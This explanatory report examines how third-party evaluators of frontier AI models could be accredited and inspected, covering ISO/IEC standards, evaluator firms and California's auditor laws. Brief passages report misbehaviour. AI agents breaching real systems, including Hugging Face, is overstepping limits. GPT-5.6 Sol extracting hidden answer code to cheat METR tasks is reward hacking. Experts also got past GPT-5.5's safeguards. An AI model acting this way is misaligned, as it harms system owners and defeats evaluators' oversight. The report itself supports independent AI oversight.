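# Accreditation and ongoing inspection of third-party AI evaluators

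## What accreditation is and where AI evaluators stand

Accreditation is formal confirmation by an authoritative body that a tester, inspector or certifier is competent and impartial for specific tasks. Much of everyday life relies on it, from blood tests to the safety marks on plugs. It barely exists in AI. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) increasingly let outside organisations test their models or assess their safety practices, but no body yet checks whether these AI evaluators are competent or stay independent of the developers they assess.

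### Who checks whom

A company that makes electric kettles tests them itself, but it has an obvious interest in the result, so it also sends samples to a testing laboratory. The laboratory measures how hot the handle gets, how much current leaks to the casing and what happens when the kettle boils dry. A certification body (sometimes a department of the same company as the laboratory) compares those measurements with a safety standard and usually visits the factory to check that the kettles on the line match the samples. It then lets the manufacturer print a mark on the base, which is the only part of this process the shopper sees.

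None of this helps if the laboratory is careless or the certifier depends too heavily on the manufacturer's business. An accreditation body looks for those faults. Its assessors read the laboratory's calibration records, question the technicians and watch them run a test. They then publish a list of the tests they found the laboratory competent to perform. This list, called the scope of accreditation, matters more than the certificate, because a laboratory accredited to test for leakage current may not be accredited to test for radio interference.

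Accreditation bodies check each other. They belong to regional cooperations, which send assessors from other member bodies to examine each one. According to IAAC, the cooperation for the Americas, a global organisation evaluates the regional cooperations before recognising them. The system therefore relies on peer review, with no final authority above it.

### The terms and the standards

Conformity assessment is the general term for showing that a product, process, system, person or body meets stated requirements. Testing is its narrowest form, in which a laboratory follows a set procedure and reports what it measured. Inspection relies more on professional judgement, as when an engineer decides whether the wiring in a new building is safe. Certification is a third party's statement that a product, person or management system meets a standard.

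Accreditation applies to the tester, inspector or certifier, not to the product being assessed. If an accredited AI evaluator reported that a model was dangerous, its accreditation would make the report more credible but would not make the model safer. In accreditation, impartiality means objectivity, so that interests and pressures do not change the result. A tester can have interests and still be impartial in this sense, which matters because the manufacturer usually pays for the test.

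Government recognition, or designation, is a legal act separate from accreditation, in which a regulator decides that a named private body may do an assessment that the law demands. The regulator may take accreditation as evidence of competence and may also ask for more. A notified body, for example, is a private certifier that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the rules for each kind of body. ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms, and five related standards matter most for AI evaluators.

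| Standard | Who must meet it | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assessing laboratories, inspectors and certifiers |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining installations, vehicles or buildings |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditing how an organisation manages quality or security |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measuring products, samples or instruments |
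| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Deciding whether a product may carry a mark |

ISO and IEC revise these standards from time to time, so the edition matters as well as the number.

An accreditation is of limited use to an exporter if nobody abroad trusts the body that granted it. Two international networks long worked on this problem. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification, according to IAAC's *International and Regional Accreditation Cooperations*. Each ran a recognition arrangement under which accreditation bodies that had passed peer review accepted one another's accreditations as equivalent. UKAS, the British accreditation body, calls this principle "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

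The two networks have merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which took over both roles on 1 January 2026 (International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*). Their arrangements dated from 2000, and the members voted to merge in 2019 (ANAB, an American accreditation body, *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*). IAF (2025) announced that a single arrangement would cover everything the two earlier ones had covered. So if a member body accredited an AI evaluator under one of the standards in the arrangement, a route to acceptance in other countries would already exist, though individual regulators could still decline to rely on it.

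### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR, a Californian nonprofit, is probably the best-known evaluator. It measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and has recently begun to assess how well developers monitor their models. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model could work covertly against its developer's intentions. Transluce, another nonprofit, examines developers' own alignment tests for gaps. All three signed agreements this autumn to work with deep access to OpenAI's systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic and access close to that of the company's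 own risk staff, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test some models before release. The UK institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its methods: automated question sets, longer tasks that a model carries out as an agent, red-teaming (experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model), and studies of how much a model helps people compared with an internet search. The quick automated tests take a few days and the deepest work takes several weeks. Government evaluators may also lack the access they need. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert effort, and that OpenAI said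 it had fixed the problem but the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

Commercial firms are entering the field quickly. The consulting company Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, and Anthropic pays for the work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Vals AI, which tests how well models do specialised professional tasks, grew from 8 to about 30 employees during 2025 and raised $40 million this August, according to newmoney's *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*. Established certifiers are entering too. In October the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three AI assessment schemes, but its language-model scheme mainly tests finished applications such as chatbots,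 according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

These organisations do different jobs under the same name. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three functions. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning its tests or reviewing the reasoning from results to conclusions. Robustness work means applying methods that the evaluator chooses itself. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. An evaluator that only supplements is close to a contractor, and its involvement shouldn't be taken for an independent check.

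### Why demand rose

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real business and government systems, several of them during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The heads of the leading AI companies then committed to independent third-party evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

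On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and creates no new law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company runs technical controls and monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses those controls. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

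A few developers had already used outside evaluation by choice. The third layer made it a public commitment by six companies, but did not settle who may carry it out. The Accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, and the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the signatories had not defined who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but her objection seems right based on the Accord's published terms.

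California has passed laws on AI auditors, and the EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed the office's proposal. The Commission presents the proposal as the office's current view, which may change.

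### What a reader of an evaluation cannot tell

Readers of an evaluator's report today have no independent evidence that the evaluator was competent or free to report what it found. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows both gaps, largely because METR was candid about them.

METR (2026) disclosed two limits on its freedom to publish: it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. Even so, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

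The difficulty in judging competence lay in the measurement. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures and gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It was right to publish all three, but a lay reader cannot know whether another capable laboratory would have handled the cheating the same way, or even noticed it.

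Evaluators also work under time limits that readers seldom see. NPR found in SecureBio's own disclosure that the evaluator got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, instead of the agreed five. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard for minimum operating conditions, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

We know about both examples only because the evaluator chose to disclose them. An evaluator that accepted worse terms and kept quiet would look more authoritative than METR or SecureBio. Evaluators also have reasons to keep quiet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her that they were careful because they wanted developers to let them back in. In AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories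 ask for better terms, including full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings. Somebody still has to check whether a given evaluator meets those conditions.

### Whether anyone holds accreditation

A search of news coverage up to early November 2026 found no AI evaluator with accreditation for testing what frontier models can do. The search did not cover the registers where accreditation bodies list the scopes they have granted, so it could have missed an obscure or very recent grant. The literature also suggests that accreditation is not yet in place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended in January that the field set up an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, along with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. The Frontier Model Forum has not yet matched evaluators'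 work to the established terms of testing and accreditation, and has left that for a later publication.

Accreditation exists for related work. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. This certification covers how a company governs its use of AI, not whether anyone can measure a model's ability to help build a weapon.

Capability testing may not be ready for accreditation. Before its renaming in February 2025, the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify with confidence that a system is safe. Accreditation would attest only that an evaluator can run a named test properly and report honestly what the result supports, so the institute's judgement does not rule it out. But a laboratory cannot easily show competence in a method that nobody has validated. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation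 at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. An accreditor would probably have to begin with a few fairly stable tests and exclude the rest.

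## Choosing the standard to accredit against

An accreditation body assesses an organisation against a particular standard, and the right standard for an AI evaluator depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose a developer wants outside support for four different statements.

A developer may want to show that it governs its AI work properly, with written policies, named people in charge, risk assessments and regular reviews. ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements for such a system, called an AI management system, and a certifier audits the developer against them. The accreditation body assesses the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and a newer supplement, ISO/IEC 42006.

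A developer may want to publish a score, for example that its model solved 62% of the tasks in a hacking test. Producing that score is laboratory work, so ISO/IEC 17025 applies. The accreditor would examine the test method, the software and the people who ran the test, but not whether 62% is alarming.

An AI developer may want an expert's opinion that its safeguards are adequate. Measurements help but rarely settle the question, so ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard, is the closest fit. Under this standard, the accreditor has to look more closely at the inspectors' experience and how they reach their judgements.

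ISO/IEC 17065 would apply to an evaluator that certifies that a model meets a published requirement, such as a limit on how much it helps someone grow a pathogen. Somebody has to write the requirement first, though, and for dangerous capabilities few usable ones exist outside the developers' own policies.

Accreditation for one of these jobs is not evidence of competence in the others, and almost all existing accreditation in AI is for certifying management systems.

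### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, July 2025) applies to certifiers that want accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 work. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria AIMS* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certifiers, requires certifiers to comply with both 17021-1 and 42006 to be accredited, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page also lists 42006 among its requirements. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't bind developers, and it has no rules for organisations that test models. METR would have to meet it only if it sought accreditation to certify management systems.

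NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist for certifiers applying for accreditation. It sets out the two standards clause by clause, which makes the additions easy to see.

Most of the requirements that ISO/IEC 42006 adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1 concern competence. 17021-1 leaves each certifier to work out what its auditors must know. Under 42006, an auditor needs education or training equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. The auditor must also have spent ten days auditing, or taken part in three management-system audits, within the past five years. Team leaders need experience under someone who has done three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Information-security audits can count instead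 for a transition period of up to two years, presumably because few people had done three ISO/IEC 42001 audits by 2025.

The audit team as a whole must understand AI risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias and machine-learning methods. It must also be able to trace signs of a seriously harmful incident back to the part of the management system that failed. But it is not required to know how to design a capability test, or how to do elicitation (using prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability). A certifier must set extra criteria for each client's technical field, so it could require those skills for a frontier developer, but it does not have to.

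The impartiality rules are strict. 17021-1 bans certifiers from management-system consultancy and from letting the people who audit a client decide on its certificate. 42006 adds that a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection", or outsource its own audits. An AI evaluator that helps a developer design safeguards would therefore struggle to certify that developer. Certifiers must also hold insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' annual revenue, which could be expensive for a small firm auditing one of the largest AI companies.

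A certifier also cannot shorten an audit to win a client, because a mandatory annex governs how audit time is calculated. In ISO/IEC's final draft, the calculation started from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. According to NABCB (2026), it also depends on the client's role, with separate calculations for AI producers, for developers or providers, and for users. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises companies to add up the hours of staff who work on AI part-time and convert them to full-time equivalents. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts the yearly follow-up audit at two to five days or more, a third of the time of the first audit, which implies roughly six to fifteen days or more for the first. A certifier can therefore audit a whole management system in less than the 20 business days that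 a model evaluation often needs, according to AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions.

42006 also has a rule on access that could help AI evaluators, who today can accept whatever access the developer offers. Before the audit, the client must declare any relevant information it will not show, which can include source code and raw data. If the certifier decides that it cannot audit the system adequately without that information, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access.

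The final certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability, the document in which the client lists the controls it applies. It must also carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

### Who holds accreditation and who holds certificates

Accreditation bodies began accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 before ISO and IEC had finished 42006. ANAB recognised Schellman as its first in 2024, according to IBM, a Schellman client. IAF (2025) reported that Canada's accreditation body assessed its first certifier against a draft of 42006 and then began moving that certifier to the final text. Intertek (2025) announced in July that JAS-ANZ, the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand, had accredited it.

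Around September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation and twelve more working on applications. Its assessors were watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI was the first to be accredited. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), a BSI press release, announced the UKAS accreditation alongside one from RvA, the Dutch accreditation body. In it, BSI also warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited firms selling AI audits, though as an accredited firm it has an interest in saying so. ANAB has accredited DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and Sensiba, according to the companies' announcements.

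ISO/IEC 42001 certification is uneven among frontier developers. Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025. Microsoft has one for Azure AI Foundry Models, its service for running AI models, and for Security Copilot. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* describe a certificate, issued by Schellman, that covers only the Amazon cloud services named on it. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (28 July 2026) lists security and privacy assessments but not ISO/IEC 42001.

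A certificate's scope can confuse even a careful reader. According to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, Microsoft's certified service includes OpenAI models. A customer could therefore use an OpenAI model through a service with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although OpenAI lists no such certificate of its own. The certificate concerns how Microsoft manages its service and should not count as evidence of how OpenAI trained or tested the model.

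### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. The company said this independently validated its comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It listed policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring, transparency measures, and assigned responsibilities. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for the certificate dated 21 October 2025. Neither page specifies which models or parts of the company the certificate covers. Readers have to check the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

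A reader can reasonably conclude from the certificate that Anthropic had a documented way of managing AI risks and that Schellman's auditors found the company was following it. Auditors gather information mainly by interviewing staff, watching how people work and reading records. They examine only a sample of the evidence, and their report to the client has to include a disclaimer saying so.

The certificate includes no finding about any model's dangerous capabilities, and the auditors did not have to measure whether Claude could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. If Anthropic's own tests had found that it could, Schellman might have issued the same certificate, as long as the company followed its procedures for handling the result. If those tests had been too weak to reveal an ability the model had, the auditors might well have missed the problem. Schellman also did this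 work six months before 42006 was published, so ANAB could not yet have held it to that standard's rules on auditor competence.

### How far to rely on management-system certification

One advantage of management-system certification is that the auditors already exist and accreditation bodies already know how to supervise them. Interviews and records might also reveal problems that testing the finished model will not, such as a team skipping a test to meet a launch date or nobody having the authority to stop a release. The certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit every year, whereas a report on one model soon goes out of date. A product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 can also reuse the certificate to avoid repeating work, according to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006.

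The main reason not to rely on this standard is that the developer sets much of what it is audited against. In the second stage of the first audit, the auditors check that the developer follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They must also check that it has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, so it can't leave out controls at will. Even so, a developer that halts a release at the first sign of help with biological weapons and one with a far looser threshold could both pass. The one with the looser threshold may pass more easily, because its rules are easier to follow.

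It's also hard to tell from outside how demanding an audit was. IBM completed certification for its Granite models in under three months, and the auditors found no failures to meet the standard. This may be a sign of mature governance, as IBM concluded, but an undemanding audit would have produced the same result.

Under 17021-1, companies may not describe their certificates in a way that suggests the certifier has certified a product. IBM nevertheless writes that the certification validates that Granite "aligns with internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI", and Microsoft writes in a headline that two products achieved certification. A hurried buyer could easily read either statement as a product label, though neither quite is one.

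Desai has a commercial interest in this question because her firm, Schellman, issued the Anthropic, AWS and IBM certificates. Her article is most persuasive when she concedes that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, assurance firms understand governance and controls, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. That limits what her own firm can claim. She also points to a new joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Frontier developers probably need a similar combination. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth having, but it should not be enough on its own to meet the White House Accord's commitment to outside assessment.

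### Splitting an evaluation report into claims

A typical evaluation report mixes several kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph. The table below separates the claims in an invented report on a model, M. The evaluator tested M's hacking ability and reviewed the developer's safeguards.

| Claim in the report | Standard that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M solved 41 of 60 hacking tasks with the tools and budget described | ISO/IEC 17025 | It is a measurement by a stated method |
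| M succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours | ISO/IEC 17025, if the method is sound | It is an estimate, so the laboratory must justify the calculation too |
| Six experts found no way around the safeguards in 40 hours | ISO/IEC 17025 or 17020 | It is a test record, but it depends heavily on the experts' skill |
| The safeguards are adequate against a moderately skilled attacker | ISO/IEC 17020 | It is a professional judgement |
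| M is below the developer's published threshold for cyber risk | ISO/IEC 17065, if the threshold is precise enough | It is a decision against a published requirement |
| The developer has a working process for testing models before release | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with 42006 | It concerns the management system |
| M cannot run a hacking campaign on its own | None | Failed attempts do not prove inability |
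| M did not hide its abilities during the tests | None yet | It needs a validated method of detection |
| Releasing M carries little risk of catastrophe | None of these | It is a forecast about the world |

Of the debatable assignments, the threshold claim is the most likely to cause trouble, because a developer may define its threshold in words such as "significant help to an attacker". Two competent certifiers could read that differently and reach opposite decisions about the same test results. Until someone writes a more precise requirement, an evaluator would do better to present the claim as an expert judgement under ISO/IEC 17020.

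The evaluator can keep part of the claim about inability by narrowing it. "M did not complete the campaign in 50 attempts under these conditions" is a test result, and a laboratory could be accredited to produce it. The conclusion that M cannot complete the campaign is the evaluator's own inference, and the report should present it as one.

The claim about catastrophe is harder to repair because it depends on who will use M, what attackers will try and how well others will defend themselves. Testing M more thoroughly would settle only part of it. ISO/IEC 17029 covers bodies that check whether claims, including claims about the future, are plausible. An accreditor might one day use it here, but the evaluators would first need an agreed way to judge such forecasts.

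Accreditation as both a laboratory and an inspection body would cover only the first four claims in the table. The threshold claim would need accreditation as a product certifier, unless the evaluator presented it as an expert judgement, and the claim about the developer's testing process would need accreditation as a management-system certifier. No standard in the table fits the claims about inability, hidden abilities and catastrophe, which are probably the ones most readers care about. An accreditation symbol on the cover of the evaluator's report would make these claims seem more credible than the accreditation justifies, so the report should state beside each claim whether the accreditation covers it.

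## Deciding who accredits

Nobody yet accredits evaluators of frontier AI for work such as hacking tests. A national accreditation body such as UKAS could do it, as could a government agency, a new body set up to oversee AI auditors, or a standards body run by the AI industry. Each has a different weakness, and most of the weaknesses concern legal power or capture, in which supervised organisations gradually come to steer their supervisor.

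| Candidate | Legal power | Technical knowledge | Funding | Likeliest route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National accreditation body | Can withdraw its own accreditation | Strong on procedure, borrowed on AI | Mostly fees from the bodies it accredits | Wanting to keep clients |
| Government agency | Whatever the statute grants | Depends on whom it can hire | Taxes, fees or both | Politics, and staff leaving for developers |
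| New oversight body | Whatever the statute grants | Could be high after some years | Probably a levy on auditors or developers | A tiny industry that supplies its staff and money |
| Industry standards body | Contracts with its members | High from the start | Developers | The companies under test control it |

### What each candidate would bring

In the EU, Regulation 765/2008 requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, which must not seek profit. It may not advise the laboratories and certifiers it accredits, sell the services they sell, or compete with accreditation bodies in other member states. A French laboratory therefore can't normally seek a more lenient accreditor in Germany. The United States has several accreditation bodies, including ANAB, and a laboratory there can choose among them. Peer review limits how lenient these bodies can become, but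 they still have an incentive to attract laboratories by being lenient.

Accreditation bodies already have trained assessors, appeal procedures and a route to acceptance abroad, but they have no power over evaluators that don't need accreditation. If ANAB accredited an AI evaluator and later withdrew the accreditation, the evaluator could keep selling its services unless a law or a client required accreditation. These bodies would also have to rely on outsiders for AI expertise. They usually bring in specialists as technical assessors, but the field is so small that most qualified people already work for an evaluator, a developer or a government institute. An assessor from one evaluator might end up judging another that competes with it for grants and access.

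A legislature can give a government agency stronger powers, including the power to demand records, enter premises and forbid someone to practise. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, already recognises private testing laboratories itself. For frontier AI, the obvious agencies are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which know the tests well. But both run their own evaluations, so they would be judging organisations that do the same work. The EU bars its accreditation bodies from doing the work they accredit others to do, which seems a sensible rule to copy.

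Brundage and colleagues proposed the third candidate, an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It could specialise in AI from the start, without also having to cover fields such as asbestos testing and medical imaging. But it would take years to build and would need legislation before it could compel anyone.

An industry body could start soonest, because developers have the money and much of the knowledge, and under the White House Accord they are already supposed to work out standards among themselves. They could reasonably write the test methods that another organisation uses to accredit evaluators. Letting developers accredit evaluators themselves is much harder to defend, because the companies under test would decide who is fit to test them. They could use strict entry rules, which would look like quality control, to shut out an evaluator that had embarrassed a member.

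### How California settled on a state agency

California made the choice on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework".

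California's Legislature twice changed the proposed accreditor in SB 813. *SB 813* (2026), a bill-tracking page from the Californian news organisation CalMatters, has digests of the successive versions. Under the earliest, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each body would have certified AI models under its own plan for reducing risk, and withdrawn the certificate from any model that fell short. If a developer was sued over a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

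A later version replaced the Attorney General with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which could charge applicants fees. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a stricter one for best practice in safety. The Legislature then dropped the commission too and gave the work to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology.

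California considered a law-enforcement office and a specialist commission before settling on an administrative agency. The final law also omits the fee power and the presumption of reasonable care that had been proposed earlier. Dropping the presumption was probably an improvement, since a careless verifier could otherwise have left an injured person without compensation. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the exact meaning unclear.

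### What SB 813 asks of an IVO

The enacted text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires an applicant to describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The applicant must also supply any documents the agency needs to verify the application.

The agency writes the criteria for designation. At a minimum, it must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable methods, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and stays free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

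That ban stops the most blatant abuse, which is paying a bonus for a clean report. It doesn't address a more common worry: an evaluator on a flat fee still wants next year's contract, and the developer may not rehire one that was severe.

Developers will also have a say in the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Good criteria would be hard to write without these engineers, and including rivals may stop one company from shaping the rules around its favourite evaluator. But this won't help where all the developers want the same thing, such as short evaluations or narrow access. The agency may consult consumer and labour groups, but the law doesn't guarantee them a place in the working groups.

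SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build or sell AI in California.

### What AB 1405 asks of an auditor

Anyone who wants to carry out a "covered AI audit" must register under AB 1405. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a review of whether they do so would probably count. METR's time-horizon measurement doesn't obviously count, unless it forms part of such a review.

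The same doubt affects SB 813. Under the bill's definitions, an IVO is an AI auditor, and an AI auditor is someone who conducts covered audits. But under another clause, an IVO can register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency will have to decide whether an organisation that only tests capabilities can apply.

Registering mostly means filling in a form. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out what an auditor must provide: contact details, the laws it audits against, a description of up to 500 words, any accreditations it holds, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must explain the basis for any claim that the auditor's methods are accurate or valid, but the law doesn't require the agency to check the explanation before issuing a registration number. The auditor must display that number on its advertising. The agency's website will state that registration is not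 an endorsement by California, but clients may well take the number for one.

The independence rules have more substance:

- An auditor may not take on a client if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for the client.
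- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody working on the audit may look for or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way.

The last rule was stricter in earlier versions of the bill, which barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final text, an auditor can apply for a job with the developer within days of signing the report. That is a large gap, because few people can do this work and developers pay well.

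AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from several of these rules if they follow their profession's standards. An accounting firm could therefore enter the market with its existing compliance system, while a small nonprofit would have to build one.

### Which dates apply

California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* of 18 September 2026 brought some of the deadlines forward. The agency must publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. It must open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, thirteen months early. Published summaries give conflicting dates for the registry, and Mondaq gives both May and December 2027.

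The order does not change the ban on unregistered audits, which still begins on 1 January 2029. For about a year before then, the registry will exist but auditors will not have to join it.

### Whether California must inspect anyone

An accreditor earns trust mainly by continuing to inspect the organizations it has accredited. Neither of the two laws requires anyone to do this for AI evaluators.

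Under SB 813, the agency receives documents that allow it to verify an application, and a diligent official would presumably use them. But no clause requires the agency to visit the applicant, look at its files or witness a test. The enacted law sets no expiry date for a designation, so an independent verification organization keeps it until somebody suspends or ends it. The renewable three-year term in the earliest version would at least have forced a second look.

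Each year, the IVO sends the agency a report that summarises its standards and methods, describes relevant changes in its governance or funding, and updates its application. The law doesn't require the report to include a list of completed audits, the mistakes the IVO has found in them or the complaints it has received. The IVO may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This permission covers the documents the IVO provides, with no exception for the state's own copy. The IVO must keep the unredacted information for five years, but no clause expressly entitles the agency to see it.

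The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, and these must take six matters into account:

1. failure to follow appropriate standards
2. material misrepresentation in an application, audit report or required disclosure
3. conflicts of interest that impair independence
4. inadequate documentation
5. conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
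6. lapses in cybersecurity

The list is sensible, but an official would struggle to discover most of these faults without actively investigating. For example, someone has to ask for an IVO's records to find out that they are poor. The law provides grounds for punishment but leaves detection to chance or to whatever checks the agency chooses to add.

AB 1405 relies on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency "may investigate" once it has a report. It may also obtain the information it reasonably needs. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. An investigation is compulsory only when the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, in which case the California Board of Accountancy must investigate. METR and Apollo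 Research aren't accounting firms, so the agency could choose whether to take any of these steps in their case.

Complaints work best when many people can see the fault, as when diners report a dirty restaurant. An AI auditor gives its report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to give a copy to the state or the public. A developer has no reason to complain about a flattering report, so the most likely complainant is one of the auditor's own employees. The law is well designed for this case because it forbids auditors to silence or punish staff who report violations. It also requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, so an investigator could review it.

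The agency could still build an inspection programme. It may adopt regulations under AB 1405, and it could probably make consent to inspections a condition of designation under SB 813. That would take staff and money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

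The final law allows annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors split a $5 million bill equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a consulting company could easily afford but which might force a small nonprofit to close. With 500 auditors, the fee would fall to $10,000, which may be more realistic because the registry isn't limited to frontier AI. Still, the example shows how the cost of supervision can become a barrier to entry. Basing the fee on revenue would reduce the problem.

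### What the November report recommends

Newsom's order also asked for advice on further measures, such as having developers' safety frameworks verified "pursuant to standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". Read literally, this wording would have let the verifier choose the standards it applied.

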